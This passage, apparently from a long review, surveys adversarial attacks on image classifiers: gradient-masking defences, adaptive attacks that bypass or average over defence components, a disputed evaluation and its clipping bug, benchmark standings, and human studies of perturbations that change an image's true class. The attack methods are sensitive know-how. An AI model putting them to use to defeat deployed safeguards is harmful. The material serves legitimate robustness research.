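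*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a model that resisted gradient attacks for a reason that was hard to spot. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, briefly and with tiny adjustments. On CIFAR-10, 50 steps of PGD with five restarts reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to 0% but left the combined model with 88%. Because the front end barely changed the images, an attacker could ignore it when calculating gradients and use those of the classifier behind it. This attack reduced the combined model's accuracy to 0%.

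AutoAttack's random search, which needs no gradients, also broke this single model. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three models and picked one at random for each query. The random selection disrupted the random search, while the front ends still disrupted the gradient attacks. One such combination, made from adversarially trained classifiers, kept 90.8% accuracy under attacks from the AutoAttack package, but only 18.2% on images made by attacking the classifiers without their front ends.

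Attacks like this one, designed for a particular defence, are called adaptive. Testers have standard ways to build them. If a component has misleading gradients, the tester can leave it out or replace it with a smoother one during the search. If a defence behaves randomly, the tester can average the gradient over many runs. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) reworks the Carlini–Wagner attack itself for one unusual type of network layer. In every case, the attack succeeds only if the finished image fools the complete defence.

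Some signs that an attack is too weak don't require a new attack to detect. With the largest possible budget, an attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero, but it did not for the models with front ends or for some of the ballot classifiers. Random search should not beat an attack that uses the gradients, yet it did against the single models with front ends. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct check. They retrain the last layer of the defended model so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then see whether the attack finds it.

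### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published this defence in 2024. It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax first lowers the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. Under AutoAttack, with changes kept within the usual limit of 8/255, the public version had an accuracy of about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Also encouragingly, when someone started from a blank image and altered it without limit until the model classified it as a cat, the result had catlike features.

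Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that the defence was masking its gradients. The original attack passed Zimmermann's check only 60% of the time. Zhang's team replaced CrossMax with a simple average during the search, averaged over the defence's randomness, and refined the altered images against the complete defence over repeated rounds. The table gives the percentage of 100 test images that the model still labelled correctly as they added each step. The last row gives the corrected result from February 2025.

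| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + images made against the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + refinement against the complete defence | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| + repeated rounds | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Corrected attack | 11 | 14 |

The near-zero results depended on a programming error, which Fort (2025) found when he could not reproduce them and describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Within each round, the program clipped the image to within 8/255 of its starting point, but each new round started from the previous round's output and measured the limit from there. The largest change from the original image therefore grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 15.8/255, 23.6/255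 and 30.5/255 in the next three. With up to 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255.

No classifier could pass at that limit, because changing each pixel by up to 128/255 can turn any picture into the same uniform mid-grey. A model gives that grey picture a single label, which is wrong for nine-tenths of the images in a balanced set of ten classes. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later.

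After correcting the program, Zhang and colleagues still cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These results still support their main conclusion that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the defence. A model that always gives the same label would have a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, so 11% shows almost no real resistance. On CIFAR-100 such a model would have only 1%, so the 14% may reflect some real resistance, although a better attack could lower it.

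Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which combines all 54 layers of its network. This does not contradict the 14%, because it comes from a different model and Fort's own attack. The 14% was also measured on only 100 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 8% to 22%.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack within 8/255 should count. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two altered images that had fooled the defence, a house labelled as a road and a sea labelled as a mountain. The audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly agreed with the model. If the alterations had changed the true labels, the model was not wrong. But two selected images and a restricted choice of answers are not enough to establish how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues reply that other successful perturbations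 look meaningless. They also note that the catlike pictures were not evidence of robustness, because this fragile model produced them just as many robust models do.

### Checking the altered inputs

The faulty program had enforced its limit in every round, so a check built into the same loop would have passed. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to save the altered images to disk and examine them with a separate script. Such a script should load the original images from the dataset, not from the attack program, and confirm three conditions for each altered image:

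- max |x′ − x| ≤ ε, so the largest change from the original is within the budget;
- 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 for every pixel, or whatever range the model accepts;
- h(x′) ≠ y, so the complete defence really gives a wrong label by the test's rules.

The first comparison would have exposed the error in the second round, when the change was already almost twice the limit. The label check matters most when the attacker worked on a simplified version of the defence, because an image that fools the simplified version may not fool the real model. If the defence is random, the script should run the model again with fresh randomness so that one lucky draw does not count as a success. It should also test the images in the form the model will receive, because ordinary image files round brightness to whole levels, which can undo a finely tuned perturbation.

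These checks can show that a reported success stayed within the attack's limits, but they can't show whether the attack was strong enough or whether the true label changed.

### The current benchmark

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved it with a large network that they published in 2024 and trained with 300 million synthetic images. The network labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so out of every 100 test images it gets about 6 wrong without an attack and another 20 under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 98 defended models in July and found none published after 2024.

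RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model, citing its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and when testers adapted PGD to get around this operation, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the network it was meant to improve. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench likewise lists a MeanSparse model at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack, behind the leader's 42.66%.

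Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher figure, not on the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper. Their adversarially trained transformer, a different type of network from the leaderboard's top models, reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10. They tested it only with AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack could still lower the figure. It is more credible than MeanSparse's 75.28%, however, because the model has no added component of the kind that masked gradients in the cases above.

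Defences have improved substantially since the early ones. RobustBench lists the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, and an ordinary undefended network at 0%. But robustness still comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel calculates that the 98 defended models are, on average, 12 percentage points less accurate on these images than the best undefended model, and about 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models with the same or a similar design.

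## Perturbations that change the true class

The norm-ball test assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes an input's true class. Whether this holds depends on the size of the smallest perturbation that does change it.

### The smallest class-changing perturbation

Jacobsen and colleagues made their invariance adversarial examples, whose true label changes while the model label does not, with a network that could also run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They took the class scores that the network computed for one photograph and the remaining internal values from a photograph of something else, then ran the network in reverse on the combination. The resulting image mostly resembled the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.Tramèr and colleagues, who limit the size of the perturbation, consider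 only the final label and require that the altered input still have a true label. Whether such an input can exist within a budget depends on how far the original x is from the nearest input of another class. With c again standing for the true label and Δ for a perturbation, this distance is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : c(x + Δ) is a class other than c(x) }

Turning x into a smudge does not count as changing its true class, because a smudge has no class. On the number line used earlier, ε*(x) is the distance from x to 0, where the true class changes.

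Nobody can compute ε*(x) for images, because a person would have to judge every nearby image. A single alteration that changes the true class gives an upper limit. For the 3 that turned into a 5 when 20 pixels changed, ε*(x) is at most 20 pixels. Failed attempts give no lower limit, since a better choice of pixels might have worked.

### Budgets on either side of ε*(x)

Suppose 20 pixels is the smallest change that turns an image of a 3 into another digit, in this case a 5. A robustness test that allows changes of up to 25 pixels includes the 5 but still requires the label 3, so a model can pass only by mislabeling it. Adversarial training with the same budget would teach the model to label the 5 as a 3.

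If the budget is 19 pixels, every change in the ball is harmless, but many other harmless changes lie outside it. Moving the whole digit one pixel to the side usually alters far more than 19 pixels, but the digit remains a 3. A model can mislabel the shifted digit and still pass the robustness test. Photograph classifiers can also go badly wrong outside the ball. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that four robust models agreed with people only at chance level on images built to make pairs of the models disagree.

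Tramèr and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. It limits what a norm-ball test can guarantee, not how good a model can be. A perfect classifier would label both the 5 and the shifted 3 correctly but fail the test at 25 pixels.

Stability alone proves little, since a model that gives every input the same label is also stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a more realistic model that turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether it is above half brightness, before classifying the digit. MNIST digits are nearly black and white already, so moderate changes to each pixel rarely affect the result. But this step also removes grey strokes just below the threshold, so a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become the same image.

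The same paper shows how a search for changed labels can fail to reveal any errors in a flawed model. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates on one of two spheres with the same centre, and its true class is the sphere it lies on. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer sphere 1.3. The model estimates the point's distance from the centre but does not use 10 of the 500 coordinates.

An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can increase the numbers the model ignores and shrink the others, keeping the point on the outer sphere while the model underestimates its distance from the centre and answers "inner". This attack is impossible from the inner sphere, because ignoring numbers can only make a point seem closer to the centre. But the attacker can increase the ignored numbers until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the model will still answer "inner". A tester who started only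 from inner points and looked for changes in the model's answer would miss this error.

### A distance that matches the true label

The trade-off would disappear under a distance that placed every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. A budget just below ε*(x) would then include all changes that preserve the true label and none that alter it. But such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

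Tramèr and colleagues prove this as follows. With such a distance, someone could pick one example of each of the ten digits and give any new image the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 3, the example 3 must be the closest, because it is the only one with the same true label. This nearest-neighbour classifier would never make a mistake. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise, which satisfies the condition.

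However, the condition is much stronger than necessary for a robustness test. On the number line, 0.1 is closer to −0.1, which belongs to the other class, than to 0.9, which belongs to the same class. Ordinary distance therefore fails the condition, even though changing 0.1 by up to 0.05 never changes its true class.

In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured both properties on real datasets, taking the distance between two images to be the largest change to any pixel. In MNIST, the closest training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, but some images of the same digit are 1.0 apart, the largest distance possible. For CIFAR-10, the figures are 0.211 and 1.0. Both datasets violate the lemma's condition by a wide margin, even though their classes are separated. The lemma thus rules out a budget that covers all harmless changes and nothing else. It does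 not rule out a smaller budget that is safe around each input, but such a budget would leave the remaining harmless changes untested.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that several more elaborate alternatives to pixel norms, including one based on a network's internal values, did not fit human perception either. A distance that relies on a trained network is also affected by that network's mistakes.

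When a formula gives the true label, a tester can rule out perturbations that change it. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a theoretical study, the label depends only on how far the input lies along one known direction. The adversary may change the input only at right angles to that direction, so the label stays the same however large the change. Testers can't do this for handwritten digits because nobody has a formula for their true labels.

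### How people read altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues therefore altered MNIST digits and asked people to read them. Their program for changing only a few pixels worked in four steps:

1. Rotate, shift, slant and resize training images of other digits, and pick the result closest to the original.
2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
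3. Copy different combinations of these clusters into the original.
4. Choose among the results with a generative network that scores how much an image looks like a real example of the new digit.

In one case, a single cluster out of three turned an 8 into a 3. The successful alterations changed 26 pixels on average. When the budget limited the change to each pixel instead, the program picked a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moved every pixel of the original toward it by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

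Forty people each read 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous about 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the study, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. By the 70% rule from the first section, the alterations changed the true label at these rates:

| Alteration | Successful |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
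| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The program's rates understate how many digits can change class, since a person editing by hand more than doubled the rate at a budget of 0.4. Hand editing helped much less at 0.3, probably because the new strokes were too faint. On a black background, an editor can draw a new stroke only as bright as the budget and dim an old white stroke only by the same amount. The new digit is much easier to see when its strokes reach a brightness of 0.4 next to old ones at 0.6 than when they reach 0.3 next to old ones at 0.7.

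The researchers then ran six models on the program's successful alterations. The table compares three of them on the usual test, which counts the original label as correct, and on how often their labels match those given by the people who read the altered digits. Binary-ABS is a defence that first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
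|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained with PGD at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

All five defended models agreed with people less often than the undefended model, both here and on the few-pixel alterations, where the undefended model agreed 80% of the time and the defended models between 27% and 58%. Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger alteration is more likely to change the model's label too.

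These percentages are based on few images, since only 21 of the program's 100 alterations at 0.3 met the 70% rule. The comparison also includes only digits whose true label changed, so it favors models that change their predicted label easily, just as the usual test favors models that rarely change it.

Tramèr and colleagues also linked the effect to adversarial training. They trained one type of network against PGD with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. The training did harm even at perturbation sizes where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on digits whose class had changed at 0.3 or more. Even training with budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement with people somewhat.

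### What a certificate proves

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a certificate as a mathematical proof that no perturbation in a specified set changes the prediction, which rules out any that a failed attack might have missed. Tramèr and colleagues examined a 2019 network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy on the MNIST test set for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

On the 100 digits that their program had altered by up to 0.4, this network returned the original label 96% of the time. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63%, because many of the images now showed something else. On the 50 handmade digits, its labels matched the human labels 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

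The proof correctly establishes that the network keeps giving the label of the original image, which rules out adversarial examples under the corrupted-instance condition. Proving that this label is right for every altered image would also require showing that ε*(x) is greater than 0.4 for each certified digit, and the handmade images show that this is false for most digits. For those digits the certificate guarantees an error, because if someone can turn a certified 3 into a 5 within the budget, the network will label that 5 as a 3.

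*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a loose certificate may fail to prove robustness that the model has. Certified accuracy can therefore underestimate accuracy on the norm-ball test, even when it overestimates how often the model is right.

### Large budgets on MNIST and small ones on photographs

This may matter less outside MNIST, because 0.3 and 0.4 are very large budgets. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared typical budgets with the smallest gap between training images of different classes. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 15% of that gap. For MNIST, the paper took 0.1 as typical, which is 14% of the gap of 0.737, while a budget of 0.4 is 54% of it.

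When the budget exceeds half the gap between classes, the norm-ball test can require two labels for the same image. An image halfway between the two closest training digits of different classes is about 0.37 from each, so it lies in both balls if the budget is 0.4. The balls do not overlap if the budget is 0.3. Yang and colleagues prove that without such overlaps there is always a classifier that labels every image in the dataset correctly and keeps that label throughout the ball around it. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets.

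However, ε*(x) can be smaller than the gap between existing images. At a perturbation size of 0.3, well under half the gap, the program of Tramèr and colleagues changed the true label of 21 out of 100 digits. The classifier in the proof would mislabel every digit changed this way, because it keeps the original label throughout the ball.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image dataset on which models withstood large perturbations, and they expected the same problem on other datasets once models became robust enough. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found it on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual perturbation budget. Some altered images look unchanged at that budget, but one frog looks partly like a deer, and at 32/255 many images appear to change class. Raising the budget for PGD training from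 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

They blame the fall on training images that no longer fit their labels. This is plausible but unproven, because larger perturbations can make training harder in other ways, and no panel of people labelled the images. They also observe that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which is one reason no single budget suits every image.

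The objection is right about the rates. Only studies with photographs can establish how often people see a new class in a photograph altered by 8/255, and the MNIST figures cannot. But checking is still necessary, because a budget that is small compared with the gaps in a dataset can exceed ε*(x) for some inputs.

### Features that are too robust

Many digits can change class at 0.4, yet a model can learn to ignore such changes and still label ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the class within a dataset and survive large perturbations but do not determine the true class.

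Their simplified example has two main features, which can be called shape and ink. Shape is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. Ink is either +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the world at large, where the two signs agree in, say, 50.5% of cases. But people who compile datasets centre and straighten the digits and leave out odd ones, which can create a strong link between ink and class. Suppose the signs agree in 95% of the dataset.

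An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of shape but not of ink. A model that relies on shape has a robust accuracy of 0% and a model that relies on ink has 95%, so training for robustness at this budget favours ink. But whenever the attacker reverses shape, the true class changes and the ink model keeps its old answer. With a budget below 0.5, the attacker can't reverse shape, so the shape model scores 100% and the ink model still scores 95%. The ranking changes at 0.5, which is ε*(x) for every input in this example.

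The full version also contains many faint features, each only slightly related to the class. An ordinary model combines them to gain a little accuracy, which lets an attacker change its label by shifting all of them slightly. The same dataset can therefore produce both oversensitive and overly invariant models, depending on the training. For MNIST, the paper suggests the number of bright pixels as an overly robust feature. Within the dataset, this number predicts 8s fairly well even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

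### Attempts at a remedy

One remedy is to break the link between such features and the class. In the simplified example, a researcher could randomise ink in the training data so that only shape predicts the class. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the training digits before the attack perturbed them. The resulting models agreed with people on class-changing alterations more often than models trained without this step, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an undefended model.

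Jacobsen and colleagues had already tried changing the training objective in 2018. The usual objective requires the right label but does not require the network to use all the evidence for it. They trained a second classifier to predict the class from the internal values that did not affect the label, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. The network then had to put information about the class into the scores that decide the label. They did not report whether the resulting network resisted ordinary adversarial examples.

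In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error. They altered 500 digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program, had ten people label them and added them to the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for four ways of training the same small network. The last column gives results for handmade class-changing digits from the earlier study.

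| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3 | Class-changing digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| PGD | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| PGD, then class-changing digits | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both kinds together gives a better balance than training on one after the other, but the resulting network is still worse than the PGD-trained one under PGD and worse than the ordinary one on class-changing digits. By the authors' calculation, it is the best choice if between 43% and 90% of the attacks change the true class. Each attack figure comes from only about 100 images, and the results fluctuated during training.

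The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead gave the ordinary network altered digits with labels assigned by the program, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. A similar problem affects standard adversarial training, where each altered image keeps the label of its original. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that even a slight alteration can make an image more ambiguous, so the original label fits it less well.

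Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the goal of keeping a model's output constant around each image. They argue that the output should change as the correct answer changes. Their models ranked near the top of RobustBench at the time, but that ranking doesn't show that the models handled class changes well, because RobustBench scores every altered image against its original label.

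Addepalli and colleagues train a model differently on perturbations that preserve the class and on those likely to change it. To make the first kind, their attack keeps the altered image similar to the original according to a network's internal values, and the model learns to give both the same label. For the second kind, the model learns a mixture of its predictions for the original and for a more strongly altered version. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks reached 35.3% accuracy at 16/255 under attacks that tend to preserve the class, compared with 30.9% for a leading method, and the two had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. But the training uses the model's own predictions in place of human labels, so it may reinforce the model's mistakes about the boundaries between classes.

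Recent results are mixed on whether ordinary adversarial training makes a network's invariances more like those of people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that left a network's response unchanged, and people recognised them more easily when they came from a robust network than from a standard one. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) forced perturbations to exceed a minimum size while keeping the model's label correct. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still labelled every image correctly when an independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of them, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. However, the most strongly altered images become coloured noise instead of showing another object, so they have no true label and do not meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of invariance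 adversarial examples.

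## How often image attacks change what people see

After an attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, people could not reliably see the original class in about 7% of the test images. This estimate comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which examined the failures of the network that still leads RobustBench. That network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, for a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three of the researchers and OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three researchers had no time limit and also labelled the unaltered versions.

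An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. An attack at 8/255 therefore made almost 3% of the test set look clearly like another class. The weaker attack used in training can also change what people see. It turned one horse into an image that people could take for either a horse or a dog.

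The rule is lenient because one confident person can outvote two others. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement before they accepted a digit's new label, and a similar standard here would probably have left fewer valid images. But the rule also doesn't account for whether the original was readable. The three people labelled 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images too. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before the attack.

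### The corrected score

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark. The network labels 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 correctly, which raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%. They also estimate a person's score by adding the average number of attacked images that people labelled correctly to the 7,371 that the network got right. This gives 90.46% on all the images and 96.46% without the invalid ones.

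Nobody checked whether those 7,371 images were valid. Since the correction removes only failures, it can only raise the network's score. If 10% of these images were also invalid, removing them would lower the corrected score to 77.7%. If they were invalid as often as the failures, at 27.7%, the score would return to exactly 73.71%. The true share is probably lower than 27.7%, because AutoAttack looks for changes that alter the network's label, and it found none on these images. But as the digits in the previous section show, a robust model can keep its label when the true class changes, and then the network's apparent success is an error.

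The estimate of human accuracy has the same gap. It assumes that people would label all 7,371 images correctly, so Bartoldson and colleagues call it an upper bound. The estimate rises to 96.46% partly because the method defines an image as invalid when people fail to label it correctly.

Removing an image can also hide a real weakness. An attack returns only one altered version of each photograph. If the altered version of a horse photograph looks like a dog, another version within the same limit on changes may still look like a horse and be misclassified. The network also mislabels 6.32% of the unaltered images, so about 632 of its 2,629 failures occur without any attack. Such a failure is genuine if the unaltered photograph is readable, whatever the attacked version looks like.

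Under the error-region condition, the network is correct if it predicts the new class that an attacked image clearly shows. Scoring the 284 images this way, and removing only those without a clear object, would give a score of about 80.1%. That figure also depends on the unchecked successes.

The paper gives a second reason to think that invalid images limit how high a model can score. It fitted formulas to the results of training networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. These formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the estimate for people, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. The match suggests that invalid images cause the predicted limit, but does not prove it. The two figures come from different attacks, and one of them is based on three labellers.

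### Larger changes to photographs

CIFAR-10 images are so small that a modest change can make a deer hard to tell from a horse. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used larger colour photographs, 224 by 224 pixels, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used a neural network to guide each change, then recruited 119 people online to say what the result showed. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

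The researchers limited the straight-line distance between the altered and original photographs to 30, with colour values from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising objects. When an adversarially trained network guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size guided by an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers.

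The table gives the distance needed to move 10% of the answers to the chosen category. For comparison, the researchers also blended each photograph with one from that category.

| Guide for the change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Network trained with a budget of 3 | 9 |
| Network trained with a budget of 10 | 11 |
| Blending with another photograph | 47 |
| Network trained with a budget of 1 | 196 |
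| Ordinary network | Not reached |

The figure of 196 must be extrapolated, because the largest distance tested was 50. Even so, the order shows that more adversarial training does not always make a network a better guide to human perception.

The main results used a distance of 30, ten times the budget of 3 used to train the best guide network, so they do not show that the network learned wrong labels from its own training images. Even at three times its training budget, the network moved only a tenth of people's answers to the chosen category.

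The results also do not carry over directly to a budget of 8/255 per pixel. In photographs of this size, shifting every colour value by 8/255 produces a straight-line distance of about 12, so a distance of 30 is about two and a half times the most that budget allows. The study does show that a budget is not safe just because random noise of that size is harmless, since a well-chosen change of the same size can turn a picture of a dog into one of a bird.

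The 90% figure also includes pictures that showed no clear object, because viewers had to pick one of the nine categories. The 60% figure is better evidence that people saw a new class, since confused viewers would rarely have agreed on the class the researchers had chosen.

### Why attacks on robust models look more meaningful

An attack on an ordinary network can shift the many faint features described in the previous section, and the result looks like the original image with a little noise. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on those features, so an attacker has to alter something larger to fool it, such as an outline, the texture of fur or the shape of a head. People also use many of these larger features.

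*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. It considers all the images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, and estimates how many independent directions they vary in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in so many directions that almost any photograph is close to it, and the nearest image in that region need not look like a cat.

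For the most robust networks, the number of directions falls to about 250. This puts the region farther from most images, so an attacker has to make a bigger change, and the result is more likely to look like the new class. The researchers illustrated this by starting with random noise and altering it until a network classified it with high confidence. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the results still looked like noise. For a network with 71%, some looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only for the classes whose regions had the fewest directions.

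The pattern held across 18 networks, but a correlation cannot show that the size of these regions causes the weakness. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident even when they label a real photograph correctly. Part of the difference may therefore come from how easily each network reaches 90% confidence.

Brain scan results are broadly consistent with this. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compared models with human brain responses in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found that the local directions of adversarially trained models matched those responses more closely than the local directions of standard models did.

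Such similarities are only partial. Reznik and colleagues found that four robust networks agreed with people only at chance level, but the average over all four had to be close to 50% because of how the test was designed. Ten people judged each picture by choosing between the opposite answers of two of the networks, so each choice matched exactly one network in the pair. The result does show that no network consistently agreed with people, even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

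The test of 17 other robust networks is more informative, because none had helped to create the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. So although a robust network can find changes that alter what people see, its labels cannot replace people's labels.

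### Brief viewing and limited choices

Some studies report that attacks influence people, but they don't show that the true label has changed. Elsayed and colleagues designed their attacks against ten networks at once and added a layer that blurred the images as the eye does. Their 38 viewers saw each image briefly, then a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

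To check that the perturbations did more than degrade the image, the researchers also tried flipping only the perturbation upside down, which adds nearly the same noise without the targeted pattern. In another test, neither answer was correct: viewers might see an aeroplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. The attacks influenced viewers' choices. But the researchers had limited the change to each pixel to 32 levels out of 255, so that viewers with more time would still see the original class. The mistakes therefore came from hurried viewing.

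Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that adversarial changes to images affect what people perceive. Such an effect can be too weak to change the class a careful viewer would give the image.

In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, the effect stayed much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste does not seem to explain it. But no participant had unlimited time, so the study does not show how people would judge the images if they could look carefully.

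The list of possible answers also affects how often people seem to agree with a machine. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement varied widely between people and images, and that much of it came from educated guesses. For instance, if only one option fits an image's colour, people may choose it without seeing the object. When the researchers controlled for the choice of answers and images, agreement fell almost to chance. Fort's lecture audience also chose from a short list, so they may also have been guessing. A study of class changes should let people answer "none of these" or "I can't tell".

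### A separate budget for each image

An attack budget of 8/255 changes what people see in some photographs but not in others, so a natural remedy is to give each image its own budget, just below the smallest perturbation that changes the class people see. A tester could attack a photograph with increasing budgets, ask people to label the results, and set the limit at the last budget before their labels change. The valid and invalid images from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that these limits would vary widely between images.

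Each limit would depend on the attack used to find it. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, the distance needed fell from an estimated 196 to 9 when the guide was a network trained with a budget of 3 instead of 1. A tester who had only the first network would have set budgets far too high. Someone may find a better guide, so a limit that seems safe today may have to be lowered later. Labelling several versions of every image would also be expensive, and the budgets would still exclude harmless changes such as moving the whole object to one side.

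### Distances modelled on perception

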